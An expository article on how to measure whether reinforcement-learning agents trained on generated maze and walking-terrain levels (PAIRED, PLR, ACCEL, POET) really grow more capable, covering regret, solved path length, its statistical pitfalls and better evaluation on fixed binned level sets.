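# Measuring Whether a Learning Agent's Behaviour Is Becoming More Complex

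## Agents, generated environments and what "more complex" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it a numerical reward. Since about 2019, several research groups have trained agents in environments that another program generates during training. They report that the environments and the agents' behaviour grow more complex together, and they often call this "emergent complexity". Their evidence is usually a rising curve of some measure, such as the number of obstacles per environment or the length of the route to the goal. Whether the curve is evidence of a more capable agent depends on what the researchers measured and how much that measure would have risen even if the agent had not become more capable.

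### An agent in a maze

Much of this work uses one small maze. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a grid of 15 by 15 cells. A wall around the border leaves 13 by 13, or 169, usable cells. Some of these hold walls, one holds the goal, and the agent starts in another. The agent has no map. At each step it observes a 5-by-5 patch of cells and the direction it is facing, then chooses an action such as turning or stepping forward.

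The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network with a memory, because many places in a maze look alike through a 5 by 5 window and the right action can depend on where the agent has already been. Training adjusts the network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

One attempt at the maze is an episode. It ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time, after 250 steps in the version used below. The return is the total reward of an episode. In this maze the only reward comes at the goal, and its size is 1 − 0.9 × (M/T), where M is the step on which the agent arrives and T is the time limit. An agent that arrives on step 25 gets 0.91, one that arrives on the very last step gets 0.10, and one that never arrives gets nothing. (Training algorithms usually also discount later rewards slightly. The figures here leave that out.)

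A level is one maze with fixed walls, start and goal. A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved at one moment of training. With a series of checkpoints, a researcher can compare an early agent and a late agent on the same level. A curve recorded during training does not allow this comparison, because the levels were changing at the same time as the agent.

### Why a program builds the levels

Agents trained on a narrow set of levels tend to fail on levels that differ only slightly from those, so researchers want a wide set. Designing a wide set by hand takes a long time and leaves cases out. No one can go through every possible level either, because there are more than 10^43 ways to place fifty walls in the 169 cells. Dennis and colleagues therefore proposed unsupervised environment design, in which the developer specifies only what can vary (here, the positions of the walls, the start and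 the goal) and a generator chooses the levels, taking the agent's current policy into account.

The simplest generator is domain randomisation, which draws every position at random, regardless of how well the agent is doing. It seldom produces anything like a maze, because randomly placed blocks rarely line up into walls and corridors.

An alternative is to reward the generator when the agent does badly. This generator adapts to the agent, but the easiest way for it to score well is to wall off the goal. Jiang (2023) notes in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that it can meet its objective by producing only impossible levels, and the agent learns nothing from those.

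Regret repairs this. For a policy π and a level θ it is the best return that any policy could get on the level, minus the return that π gets:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta)$$

Here U is the expected return and π\*_θ is the best possible policy for that level. The maze's own reward rule shows what changes when the generator maximises regret:

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Score of a generator that minimises the agent's return | Regret |
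|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10-step solution, agent has mastered it | 0.964 | 0.964 | −0.964 | 0 |
| 20-step solution, agent succeeds half the time | 0.928 | 0.464 | −0.464 | 0.464 |
| 20-step solution, agent always fails | 0.928 | 0 | 0 | 0.928 |
| 100-step solution, agent always fails | 0.640 | 0 | 0 | 0.640 |

A generator that minimises the agent's return does equally well with a walled-off goal and a solvable level the agent has not learned yet, because the return is zero on both. The agent may later learn the solvable level, but its return on the walled-off one will stay at zero, so the generator drifts towards unsolvable levels. A generator that maximises regret gains nothing from a walled-off goal or from a level the agent has mastered. It is rewarded for levels that can be solved, but not by this agent.

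As the last two rows of the table show, an unsolved level with a short solution has more regret than an unsolved level with a long one, because the reward is larger for a quick arrival. Dennis and colleagues point out that a generator therefore maximises regret by producing the easiest level the agent still fails. Once the agent learns that level, the level's regret falls towards zero and the generator has to produce a different one. This is the reason to expect levels to become more demanding as training proceeds.

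Dennis and colleagues prove that if training settles into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the agent's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They also prove that such a policy solves every solvable level, provided that some policy can do so and that the gap between the best and worst successes is smaller than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The maze's reward does not meet the second condition, because successes range from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the slowest success beats failure by only 0.1. Nor is training guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. These proofs are a good reason to try regret, but they are not evidence about any particular training run.

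### Four methods

Four methods recur in this literature. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a generator to build levels on which a second agent does well and the main agent does badly, and uses the gap between their returns as its estimate of regret. PLR, introduced in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), draws levels at random, scores each by how much the agent could still learn from it (later versions use an estimate of regret) and has the agent replay the high scorers. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, makes small random edits to high-regret levels, starting from empty rooms in the maze environment, and keeps the edited levels whose estimated regret is also high. POET, the oldest of the four, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*,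 keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with its own two-legged walking agent. It mutates the courses, trains the agents, and moves an agent to another course if the agent does better there. It screens out courses that are too easy or too hard using a hand-set range of acceptable returns rather than regret.

Exact regret requires the best policy for each level. A shortest-path calculation can supply it for a small maze, but for most environments nobody has it, so the methods estimate regret with stand-ins. These can be poor. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that the common ones tracked the agent's success rate rather than its regret. They proposed choosing levels by learnability instead, defined as p(1 − p) for a success rate p, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*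 (2026) uses that score, while Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, keep regret as the target and offer a new estimate of it. So a paper's description of its generator as maximising regret is not enough to show that the levels were at the edge of what the agent could do.

### Four meanings of "more complex"

The papers do not all mean the same thing by complexity. Jiang and colleagues measured it by the number of blocks in a level and the shortest path to the goal, both of which describe the level and leave the agent out. Dennis and colleagues tracked similar numbers, but added the path length of the mazes the agent completed, and suggested that this could count as "a measure of the complexity of the agent's learned behavior". Wang and colleagues wrote of "sophisticated behaviors". At least four different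 things are in play:

- Task size is how long or how large a task is, whatever skill it needs.
- Difficulty is how hard a task is to solve or to learn, for a stated kind of solver.
- Behavioural complexity is how much description the agent's actions need.
- Sophistication is the ability to solve kinds of problem that the agent's earlier strategies could not, whatever their size.

They often rise together, which makes them easy to confuse, but they don't have to, as the maze below shows. Only the top eight of its thirteen usable rows are included. S is the start, G the goal, # a wall and a dot an open cell.

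```
S............
############.
G............
.############
.............
############.
.............
#############
```

The shortest path is 26 moves: 12 right, 2 down and 12 left. Turns take up time steps but do not count as moves. Suppose the agent has learned only one strategy, which is to follow a wall on its left. It goes to the goal without a detour.

If the goal is moved to the left end of the seventh row, the shortest path becomes 54 moves, so the task more than doubles in size. The wall-follower still succeeds every time without a wrong turn, and it needs no new strategy. Its actions take hardly any longer to describe, because the route repeats the old pattern of long straights and double turns with the turns reversed, so only the task size changes much. An untrained agent that moves at random would find the new level much harder, so difficulty has to be stated relative to a particular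 solver.

We can instead put the goal back and change one wall, closing the opening at the left end of the fourth row and making one at the right end. The number of walls is the same and the shortest path is still 26 moves. But the right-hand column is now open down to the seventh row, with two dead-end corridors leading off it. An agent that keeps the wall on its left explores both before reaching the goal, which takes it 82 moves in total. The level has become harder for this agent, although the task is no larger and its old strategy still works. An agent that keeps the wall on its right takes 26 moves in both versions, so the level is no harder for it.

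Behavioural complexity can also rise alone. In a variant of the maze, the long straights are replaced with a narrow corridor, again 26 moves long, that bends at irregular intervals: after three cells, then one, then four, then two. The sequence of actions no longer follows a pattern, so a description has to list the bends one by one, and a compression program would shorten the sequence very little. The wall-follower still gets through as easily as before, and its actions only reproduce the irregularity of the maze.

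The original maze demands more sophistication if it has a locked door in the third row and the key in the first. The path is still 26 moves, and the successful agent's actions are almost the same, with one added to pick up the key and one to open the door. But the wall-follower treats the locked door as a wall and can't open it, so an agent that solves this level can do a kind of thing that the earlier one could not. Mead and colleagues train agents on mazes with a key and a door added to the usual grid. In most random levels the agent can ignore both, but in a small fraction the door blocks the only way to the goal, which makes the task abruptly harder on a grid of the same size.

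### Reading a rising curve

We could compare two hypothetical training runs in these mazes by the average shortest path of the levels the agent solves. In the first run, the average rises from 26 to 54 because the generator keeps moving the goal further along the corridor, and the agent follows walls throughout. In the second, the average stays at 26 while the agent learns to use keys. Using this average to measure growth in ability would wrongly rank the first run above the second.

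In real runs, a longer solved path can reflect a real gain in reliability or memory, because an agent that makes occasional mistakes has more chances to make one on a long route. That is still a different gain from learning what a key is for. An agent that becomes more reliable at one strategy can be expected to manage somewhat longer tasks of the same sort, whereas one that acquires new strategies gives us a reason, though not proof, to expect more of them. That expectation is what makes claims of open-ended learning interesting. POET was meant to keep producing new problems and new abilities without limit. Its successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), listed the lack of a general measure of open-ended progress among the reasons why the original's potential had been hard to establish.

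## How to compute solved path length

Solved path length, the average that misranked those two runs, is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, averaged over the levels the agent completed. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) had already used the shortest path alone to define a maze's complexity, ranking its four test mazes from 240 to 552 units. In 2020 Dennis and colleagues counted a maze only if the agent solved it. The number then depended on the agent as well as the maze, so they could offer it as evidence about behaviour.

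### From one level to an average

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the agent on a level until it reaches the goal or runs out of time.
2. Find the length of the shortest path from start to goal, using the full map, which the agent does not have.
3. Keep that length if the agent reached the goal, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat for many levels and average the lengths kept.

Breadth-first search does the second step. It labels the start cell 0, every open cell next to it 1, every unlabelled open cell next to those 2, and so on outwards. Each cell gets its label from the earliest wave that can reach it, so the goal's label is the fewest moves that lead there. If the search runs out of cells first, the goal is unreachable, and the length is zero by convention. In Python, with `walls` as a set of cells:

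```
from collections import deque

def shortest_path(walls, start, goal, size=13):
    dist = {start: 0}
    queue = deque([start])
    while queue:
        r, c = queue.popleft()
        if (r, c) == goal:
            return dist[(r, c)]
        for cell in ((r-1, c), (r+1, c), (r, c-1), (r, c+1)):
            inside = 0 <= cell[0] < size and 0 <= cell[1] < size
            if inside and cell not in walls and cell not in dist:
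                dist[cell] = dist[(r, c)] + 1
                queue.append(cell)
    return 0    # the goal is unreachable
```

For N levels θ₁ to θ_N, write ℓ(θᵢ) for the shortest path of level i, and let sᵢ be 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it did not. Then

$$\text{solved path length} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\ell(\theta_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i}$$

If the agent solved nothing, the fraction has no value, and the researcher has to say what the plot shows at that point.

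Solved path length uses the shortest path on the map, regardless of the route the agent walked. The wall-follower in the previous section took 82 moves through a maze with a shortest path of 26, and it adds 26 to the sum, the same as an agent that went straight to the goal. Efficiency has to be measured separately. *MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025), a set of mazes for testing language models, divides the shortest path by the number of steps taken, which for the wall-follower gives 26/82, or 0.32.

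The search above counts moves between cells, but in this maze the agent also spends a time step on every turn. *TRACED* (2025), which uses the same 15 by 15 grid with up to 60 walls, lists seven actions, of which only turning left, turning right and moving forward matter for navigation. To count actions, the search has to run over pairs of cell and facing direction, with each turn as a separate step. The 26-move maze then has a length of 28 if the agent starts facing right. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), a maze test for models that take in images and text, also includes the agent's inventory and the state of doors and gates in the search. Any level with a locked door needs this, because a search over cells alone would either treat the door as a wall and find no path, or treat it as open and miss the detour to the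 key.

Whether a level counts as solved depends on the time limit. The wall-follower makes 82 moves and ten turns, for a total of 92 actions, when the optimal number is 28. It succeeds under the usual limit of 250 steps but would fail in the 2026 maze test, which stops an attempt at three times the optimal number of actions, here 84. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022) allows 648 steps on a 16 by 16 maze, enough for an optimal agent to finish any maze of that size. Einarsson sets a generous limit on moves but also stops a model that keeps returning to the same cell, and every failure came from that second rule. Two solved path lengths are comparable only if they were measured under the same rule for success.

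### The 2020 experiment

The generator in PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues call the adversary, builds each maze one object at a time. It places the agent, then the goal, and then has 50 turns to place walls, one per turn, in any of the 169 cells. A wall placed on an occupied cell has no effect, so a maze can end up with fewer than 50 walls.

"Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design" compares PAIRED with three other ways of producing levels: domain randomisation, a minimax generator that earns reward when the agent does badly, and a minimax version that draws the agent and the generator from small populations for each episode. The last is the paper's closest approximation to POET. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds, plotted 95% confidence intervals, and picked the settings that gave the highest solved path length.

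The plots track four quantities during training: the number of walls, the distance from start to goal, the shortest path length (zero if no path exists) and the solved path length. Under domain randomisation, the first three stayed level or varied at random because the generator ignores the agent. Solved path length was about the same for minimax agents as for agents trained with domain randomisation. PAIRED began with short paths and few walls, and was the only method whose shortest path length kept increasing among mazes that had a path. Its agents also reached a higher solved path length than the others, which the paperuses as evidence that they had learned more complex behaviour.

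An appendix gives an average solved path length of about 15 for PAIRED. The average fell to about 2 when the adversary instead built mazes by sweeping through all 169 cells in order and placing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing at each one. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an untrained adversary working this way is more likely to produce impossible mazes, so that the agents learn nothing and the adversary gets no useful signal.

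The short paths may also have had a simpler cause. In the sweeping version, placing the agent or goal a second time moves it to the new cell. An adversary that picks among the four options at random therefore leaves both near the end of its sweep, an average of four cells apart. Under either explanation, a change to the generator made the score fall more than sevenfold, so the score depends on both the agent and the generator.

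If this 13 by 13 maze had no walls, two cells picked at random would be 8.7 moves apart on average, and opposite corners would be 24 apart. A generator could therefore reach an average path length of 15 without placing any walls, by moving the start and the goal farther apart. Only the difference between the plots of path length and distance to the goal comes from detours around walls.

The comparison with domain randomisation has a larger problem. Each agent was scored on the levels its own generator produced, so even if an agent trained on random levels had learned to solve every maze, its solved path length would have been no higher than the average path length in a random level. Jiang and colleagues later pointed out that the random levels in this experiment were also limited to 25 walls, half as many as PAIRED could use.

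The wall budget limits how long a path can get. Twenty-four walls can form two barriers across the room with gaps at opposite ends, creating a route of 48 moves. Forty-eight walls can form four such barriers and a route of 72 moves. Random placement will almost never produce either layout, but more walls still mean more detours. When Jiang and colleagues gave PAIRED and random level generation 50 walls each, the agents trained on random levels did better on unseen mazes.

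The 2020 curves are good evidence that, as PAIRED's generator made longer mazes, its agent learned to finish them. They are much weaker evidence that the agent could finish mazes that rival agents could not, because the rival agents did not attempt those mazes in that part of the experiment.

### What to average

The 2020 paper describes solved path length as the length of the shortest path through a maze the agent has completed, but doesn't specify how to combine many mazes into one point on a curve. Jiang specifies the mean over the levels the student solved, which is the formula above. (In PAIRED, the student is the main agent, not its partner.) Other ways of combining the mazes are also reasonable, and the choice can determine which agent scores higher.

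In this example, ten levels have shortest paths of 4, 4, 6, 6, 8, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 24 moves. Agent A solves the first eight, and Agent B solves only the last two.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over solved levels | 58/8 = 7.25 | 44/2 = 22 | B |
| Mean with failures as zero | 58/10 = 5.8 | 44/10 = 4.4 | A |
| Longest level solved | 12 | 24 | B |
| Longest length with at least 80% solved there and at every shorter length | 12 | none | A |

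Agent B fails eight levels out of ten, and its mean solved length is three times A's. The case is extreme, but its cause is common. The mean over solved levels excludes failures, so an agent can raise it by losing the ability to solve short levels. Conversely, if B learned to solve the eight levels it fails, its mean solved length would drop from 22 to 10.2, and a researcher watching only that curve would conclude that training had gone badly wrong.

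Counting failures as zero fixes this problem. On a fixed set of levels, solving one more can only raise the score, and B's improvement would raise its score from 4.4 to 10.2. The score is the success rate multiplied by the mean solved length, so A scores 0.8 × 7.25 = 5.8. But one 24-move level still counts as much as six 4-move levels, so an agent that solved only the four longest levels would score 6.6 and beat A while failing more than half the set.

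The length of the longest level solved is the easiest number to report, but it is also the easiest to inflate, because one lucky success is enough to raise it and more attempts make such a success more likely. An agent with a 10% chance of solving each level of a certain length has a 41% chance of solving at least one of five such levels and a 99% chance of solving at least one of fifty.

A threshold on the success rate is more demanding. Einarsson tested models on five mazes of each size and plotted both the largest size at which a model solved all five and the largest at which it solved at least one. These two sizes can be quite different. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, solved at least one maze at 12 by 12, but its group of models was reliable only up to 8 by 8 or 9 by 9. Without the words "and at every shorter length" in the last row of the table, B would score 24, since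 it solves the only level of that length.

Averages over completed tasks cause problems outside this literature too, and one remedy used elsewhere, comparing agents only on tasks that both completed, does not carry over. *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory* (Tsybina, Antonova and colleagues, 2026) compared a maze-walking agent with short-term memory to a version without it. In mazes with 40% of the possible walls, the agent with memory had a median route of 101.5 steps across all the mazes it completed. But the version without memory had succeeded mostly on easy tasks, such as those with the goal close to the start. On the tasks that both completed, the medians were 23 steps with memory and 188.5 without, a much larger gap than when all completed tasks were counted.

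Those figures are steps walked, which can differ between two agents in the same maze. Solved path length is a property of the level, so it is the same for both agents on any level they both solve. Agents A and B have no solved levels in common. The only useful comparison is of which levels each agent solves, and that requires giving both agents the same levels.

### What happens when the levels change

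During training the generator keeps changing the levels, and this alone can move the curve. Suppose that at time t a share q_t(L) of the generator's levels have length L, and that the agent solves a fraction p_t(L) of those. With many levels, the mean over solved levels comes to

$$\frac{\sum_L L\,q_t(L)\,p_t(L)}{\sum_L q_t(L)\,p_t(L)}$$

Learning changes p_t. The generator changes q_t. The formula gives no way to tell from the result which of them moved.

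Solved path length can rise even when the agent has not changed. For example, a frozen agent A, which no longer learns, can solve levels of up to 12 moves but no longer ones. Early on, the generator produces levels of length 4, 4, 6, 6 and 8. The agent solves them all, so its solved path length is 5.6. Later the generator produces levels of length 8, 10, 10, 12 and 12. The agent solves all of these too, and its solved path length nearly doubles to 10.4. Counting failures as zero does not fix the problem, because there were no failures. Using the longest level solved does not fix it either, because that also rises, from 8 to 12.

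In a real run the agent is also learning, and a generator that responds to the agent may offer longer levels because the agent has mastered the shorter ones. The curve is then a reasonable but imprecise sign of progress. It can lag far behind the agent's ability, as it would have for A in the early phase, and then catch up so quickly that the agent seems to have learned suddenly.

Solved path length depends on which levels are averaged, even for a single method at a single checkpoint. Jiang and colleagues found that PLR's newly drawn levels stayed at an average complexity, while the levels it replayed were considerably more complex and their paths grew steadily longer. The same checkpoint would therefore tend to have a higher solved path length on replayed levels than on new ones. A paper that reports the measure for PLR should say which levels it used.

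Researchers should also state how many attempts the agent gets at each level. Trained agents often choose their actions partly at random, so they may solve a level on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a level counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, an agent that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of getting credit after ten attempts. It is safer to replace sᵢ in the formula with the fraction of attempts that succeeded. Extra attempts on the same maze also provide little information about other mazes of that length, so it is usually better to spread a fixed number of attempts over more levels.

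### A fixed set of levels, binned by length

The remedy for most of these problems is to stop measuring on the generator's current levels. A researcher can instead build one set of levels before training, keep it out of training, and run every checkpoint of every method on it. This holds q_t constant, so any change in the score beyond chance comes from the agent. Sorting the levels into bins by shortest path, and reporting the success rate in each bin, then makes it unnecessary to choose among the averages in the table above. For the two agents from the worked example:

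| Shortest path | Levels | Agent A solves | Agent B solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10–12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 20–24 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

B's odd pattern is now obvious, though it was not visible from a score of 22. The frozen version of A would produce the same row of results at every checkpoint, apart from chance variation.

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* is a recent example of this approach. It groups 50 mazes into five bands by optimal number of actions, from 20–25 to more than 80. Three models each attempted every maze once. They succeeded in 5 of 39 attempts on mazes of 30 actions or fewer, 1 of 30 on mazes of 31 to 45 actions, and none of 81 on longer mazes. A mean over solved levels would have used only the six successes and ignored the 144 failures. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded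 in 18 of 100 attempts on the same mazes. The paper also reports a score for partial progress, with confidence intervals computed by resampling whole mazes because three attempts at the same maze are not independent.

The bins have to suit the environment. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) labels a maze easy if its path is under 5 steps, medium from 5 to 10 and hard above 10. Those labels would be of little use in the 13 by 13 room, because even an empty room would count as hard if the start and goal were in opposite corners. Bins of 1–8, 9–16, 17–24, 25–48 and more than 48 moves would at least put levels that must need a detour in the top two bins, because the shortest path can exceed 24 moves only if walls block the direct route. Some levels in the lower bins may need a detour too.

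When the agent succeeds half the time, about 100 levels per bin give a 95% interval of roughly ten percentage points either way. Ten levels give about thirty points either way. This interval covers only the uncertainty from which levels were chosen. Training runs also differ, so the researcher needs several seeds and should show the spread between them separately, as Dennis and colleagues did with five seeds.

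Random placement will fill the short bins quickly but rarely the longest ones, so the long levels have to be constructed deliberately. One option is Einarsson's method, in which a depth-first search carves out a maze with exactly one route from start to goal. It is best to build the short levels the same way, because otherwise a drop in success from one bin to the next could be due to the maze's style rather than its length. The levels should not come from any of the generators under comparison, because the agent trained with that generator would already be familiar with that kind of level.

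If a paper needs a single curve, mean solved path length, with failures counted as zero, is a reasonable choice on a set like this, provided the success rates by bin appear next to it. The longest bin should contain levels that no agent can solve at the start of training and that preferably are still difficult at the end. Once an agent solves nearly everything in that bin, the set can't measure further improvement at longer lengths, and adding longer levels then means rerunning all the saved checkpoints on them.

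## Which statistics of the environments to record

Researchers measure the agent on a fixed set of levels, but claims of emergent complexity are usually also about the levels the generator made during training. Researchers describe those levels with environment statistics, which are numbers that depend only on the level. These are easy to record because most don't require running the agent. However, each statistic responds to only some changes in a level, and a generator can raise most of them without making the levels harder.

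### Blocks, distance and path length

The usual statistics for mazes are the number of wall blocks, the straight-line distance from start to goal and the shortest path length. A room can have a low value for one and a high value for another. For example, if the start is in the top left corner of the 13 by 13 room, the goal is in the bottom left corner, and a wall crosses the middle row with one gap at its right-hand end, the room has few wall blocks, but the shortest path is much longer than the straight-line distance because it has to cross to the gap and back.

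| Maze | Blocks | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall across the middle, gap on the right | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Same wall without its left-hand block | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Same wall with the gap filled | 13 | 12 | 0 (unreachable) |
| 12 blocks stacked along the right-hand edge | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Removing one block shortens the path by two thirds, and adding one makes the maze unsolvable, so block count doesn't show how long the path is or whether the maze can be solved. It is still worth recording because it shows whether the generator is close to its wall budget.

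The straight-line distance, counted in horizontal plus vertical moves, is 12 in all four mazes. Subtracting it from the shortest path leaves the detour around the walls, which is 24 moves in the first maze and none in the second and fourth. Euclidean distance would show a detour even in an empty room. Opposite corners are 17 cells apart by that measure, but the shortest path between them is 24 moves, so there would seem to be a detour of 7.

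Recording a path length of zero for unreachable goals distorts the average. If half of a generator's mazes are impossible and the other half have an average path of 20, the overall average is 10. If the generator stops making impossible mazes, the average doubles, even though the paths in solvable mazes have not lengthened. It is better to plot the share of levels that are solvable and the average path among those levels as separate curves. The solvable share can change a lot. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) trained agents on randomly drawn pairs of a level and a task to do in it. Only 2.7% of the random pairs were solvable, but the share rose to nearly 100% among the pairs that their regret-based methods kept for training.

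### POET's thresholds for walking terrain

An obstacle course for a two-legged walker has no walls to count and no route to choose. Wang and colleagues instead describe a course by the settings that generate it. Stump height and gap width each have a lower and an upper limit, and the program draws the size of every individual stump or gap at random between the two. Roughness is a single number. (Stairs add three more settings, which the comparison below leaves out.)

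The courses are sorted by difficulty using thresholds for the upper limit of stump height, the upper limit of gap width, and roughness. All three thresholds are higher than the values in the "Hardcore" version of Bipedal Walker, an existing hard course for the same walker.

| | Stump height, upper limit | Gap width, upper limit | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcore course | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
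| POET threshold | 2.4 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Threshold as a multiple of Hardcore | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Upward mutations needed from flat ground | 11 | 14 | about 16 on average |

A course that meets one threshold is "challenging", one that meets two is "very challenging", and one that meets all three is "extremely challenging". The last row of the table follows from POET's mutation rules. For example, the first mutation of stump height sets the upper limit to 0.4, and each later one moves it up or down by 0.2.

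A course's label depends only on how many thresholds it reaches, not on how far it is above or below them. A course with stumps up to 2.2, gaps up to 5.6 and a roughness of 4.4 gets no label, while one with stumps up to 2.4 on otherwise flat ground is "challenging". The lower limit of each range does not affect the label either. If a course has four stumps with heights drawn from between 0 and 2.4, the tallest will average 1.92, but if both limits are 2.4, every stump is 2.4 high. The two courses get the same label, so a researcher should record both ends of each range and preferably the obstacles that the program actually drew.

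The labels are crude, but they did track difficulty for POET's own agents. After creating a course, POET took an average of 638 iterations to solve it if it was challenging, 1,180 if it was very challenging and 2,178 if it was extremely challenging. Wang and colleagues also trained new agents on a direct sequence of courses, from flat ground to a target course that POET had solved, using the same amount of computation as POET. These agents often solved the challenging courses, but they fell further short of the target with each step up in label. The labels therefore reflect difficulty for learners of this type, but they do not show which obstacle made a course hard.

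### ACCEL's curves

ACCEL, which edits high-regret levels, produced some of the clearest rising curves in this literature. In the maze experiment in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, it edited levels by adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. Block counts and path lengths rose quickly and ended well above those of the other methods.

Some of that rise was inevitable, because ACCEL started from empty rooms, which can only gain blocks. The next section covers how far random edits alone would raise the count. The comparison with the other methods is more informative. ACCEL's block count overtook those of both the random generator, which placed between 0 and 60 blocks (about 30 on average), and PLR, which chose its training levels from that generator's output.

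The paper also checks whether the two statistics were related to difficulty. It plots the success rate of four checkpoints against block count and path length, using 20 levels from late in training and their ancestors. The earliest checkpoint was reliable only on levels with few blocks and short paths, whereas the last solved nearly every level. This is good evidence that the levels had become harder for the early agent. The plot cannot separate the effect of block count from that of path length, since both grew along the same family lines, and the late agent had an advantage because it had trained on levels from this store.

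ACCEL classified walking terrain by POET's thresholds and labelled courses that met none of them "easy". Over 50,000 agent updates, extremely challenging courses made up a growing share of ACCEL's stored levels. The ACCEL paper argues that this growth is "completely emergent", because ACCEL selects levels only for high regret, while POET prioritises novel ones and so pushes the terrain settings up directly.

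POET measured a new course's novelty as the average distance between its settings and those of the most similar earlier courses. If earlier courses had upper stump limits of 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, a new course at 1.2 has an average distance of 0.64 from them, while another at 0.6 has an average of only 0.28. Heights cannot go below zero, so once the low values have been used, a course needs taller stumps to be novel. The difficulty labels are based on the same settings, namely stump height, gap width and roughness. POET did screen out courses that were too hard for its agents, so novelty alone could not drive the settings up. Still, POET's high values are partly a result of a selection rule that favoured them, and ACCEL had no such rule.

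That makes ACCEL's curve the better evidence that selecting for regret can produce demanding terrain. But "completely" is too strong, because ACCEL selected for an estimate of regret, and its designers also chose to start it with small obstacles, which had more room to grow than to shrink. The growing share also describes what was in the store, which the agent had not necessarily mastered. On 1,000 newly drawn extremely challenging courses, ACCEL's agents succeeded only 12% of the time, though this was far better than the 1% for PLR.

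### Proposed, replayed or solved

A researcher can compute the same statistic over different groups of levels from one run, and whether the curve rises can depend on which group they choose. Suppose a generator proposes eight mazes with shortest paths of 0, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 24. The algorithm keeps the last four for training, and the agent solves the two with paths of 10 and 12. The average shortest path is 10 for the proposed levels, 15.5 for the training levels and 11 for the solved ones.

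Proposed levels show what the generator does, so they are the right group to record for a claim about a learned generator such as PAIRED's. They are uninformative for PLR, whose random proposals stay at the same average complexity while the replayed levels become more complex. In Jiang and colleagues' improved version of PLR, the agent plays new proposals only so that the algorithm can score them, and does not learn from them. A curve of proposed levels would therefore describe mazes that had no direct effect on the agent's policy.

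Replayed levels show what the agent practised on, but their statistics depend on whether a level counts once or each time the agent plays it. A long maze played fifty times has fifty times the influence of a maze played once, yet an average over the stored levels weights them equally. Weighting each stored level by its chance of selection corrects this. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues did so when they measured which kinds of edit had produced their training problems.

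Statistics of solved levels depend on the agent as well as the environments, and they have the same complications as solved path length. They are the right statistics for the claim that an agent has coped with complex environments. POET's results for the three labels cover only courses that it both created and solved, so they are not directly comparable with the labels in ACCEL's store. The agents also differ, because each POET agent specialised in one course with its random obstacles fixed, whereas ACCEL trained a single agent for all courses. When ACCEL's agents were tested on the settings of six extremely challenging POET courses, with new obstacles drawn for every attempt, their average success rate was between 0% and 12%, depending on the course. Nine of the ten training runs did solve at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts, but that is a much weaker standard.

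The simplest precaution is to save the levels themselves, with a record of when the generator proposed each one, how often the agent trained on it and whether the agent solved it. POET stored the random seed of every course so that it could be reconstructed exactly. Anyone can then compute a different statistic, or the same one over a different group of levels, without repeating the training.

### When block count and path length disagree

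The two main maze statistics, block count and path length, can give opposite rankings of how complex two methods' environments are. Jiang and colleagues found this when they combined PAIRED with replay. In the combined method, REPAIRED, PAIRED's generator proposes levels, and the agents train only on stored levels with high estimated regret. With a budget of 25 blocks, REPAIRED's generator used significantly more blocks than PAIRED's, but its mazes had shorter paths.

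The paper offers two explanations. One is that REPAIRED's agents generalised better across path lengths, so lengthening the route was no longer a good way to make them fail and the generator had to use more blocks instead. The other is that REPAIRED's generator was trained less, because it learns only when it proposes a new level, which is about half the time at a replay rate of 0.5. Jiang and colleagues found that REPAIRED's paths were longer than PAIRED's after adjusting for this, and expected REPAIRED's paths to catch up in a longer run.

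If the first explanation is right, REPAIRED's agents should lose less of their success rate than PAIRED's as paths get longer, which could be tested on a fixed set of levels sorted by path length. If the second is right, most of the gap should disappear when both curves are plotted against the number of generator updates. The proportional adjustment only roughly approximates this second test, because it assumes that path length grows at a steady rate.

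Neither statistic reliably indicated which method trained the better agent. On unseen test mazes, REPAIRED's agents had an average return of 0.4 and PAIRED's had 0.2, a ranking that matched block count but not path length. Agents trained on random levels also scored 0.4, although both statistics stayed flat throughout for those levels.

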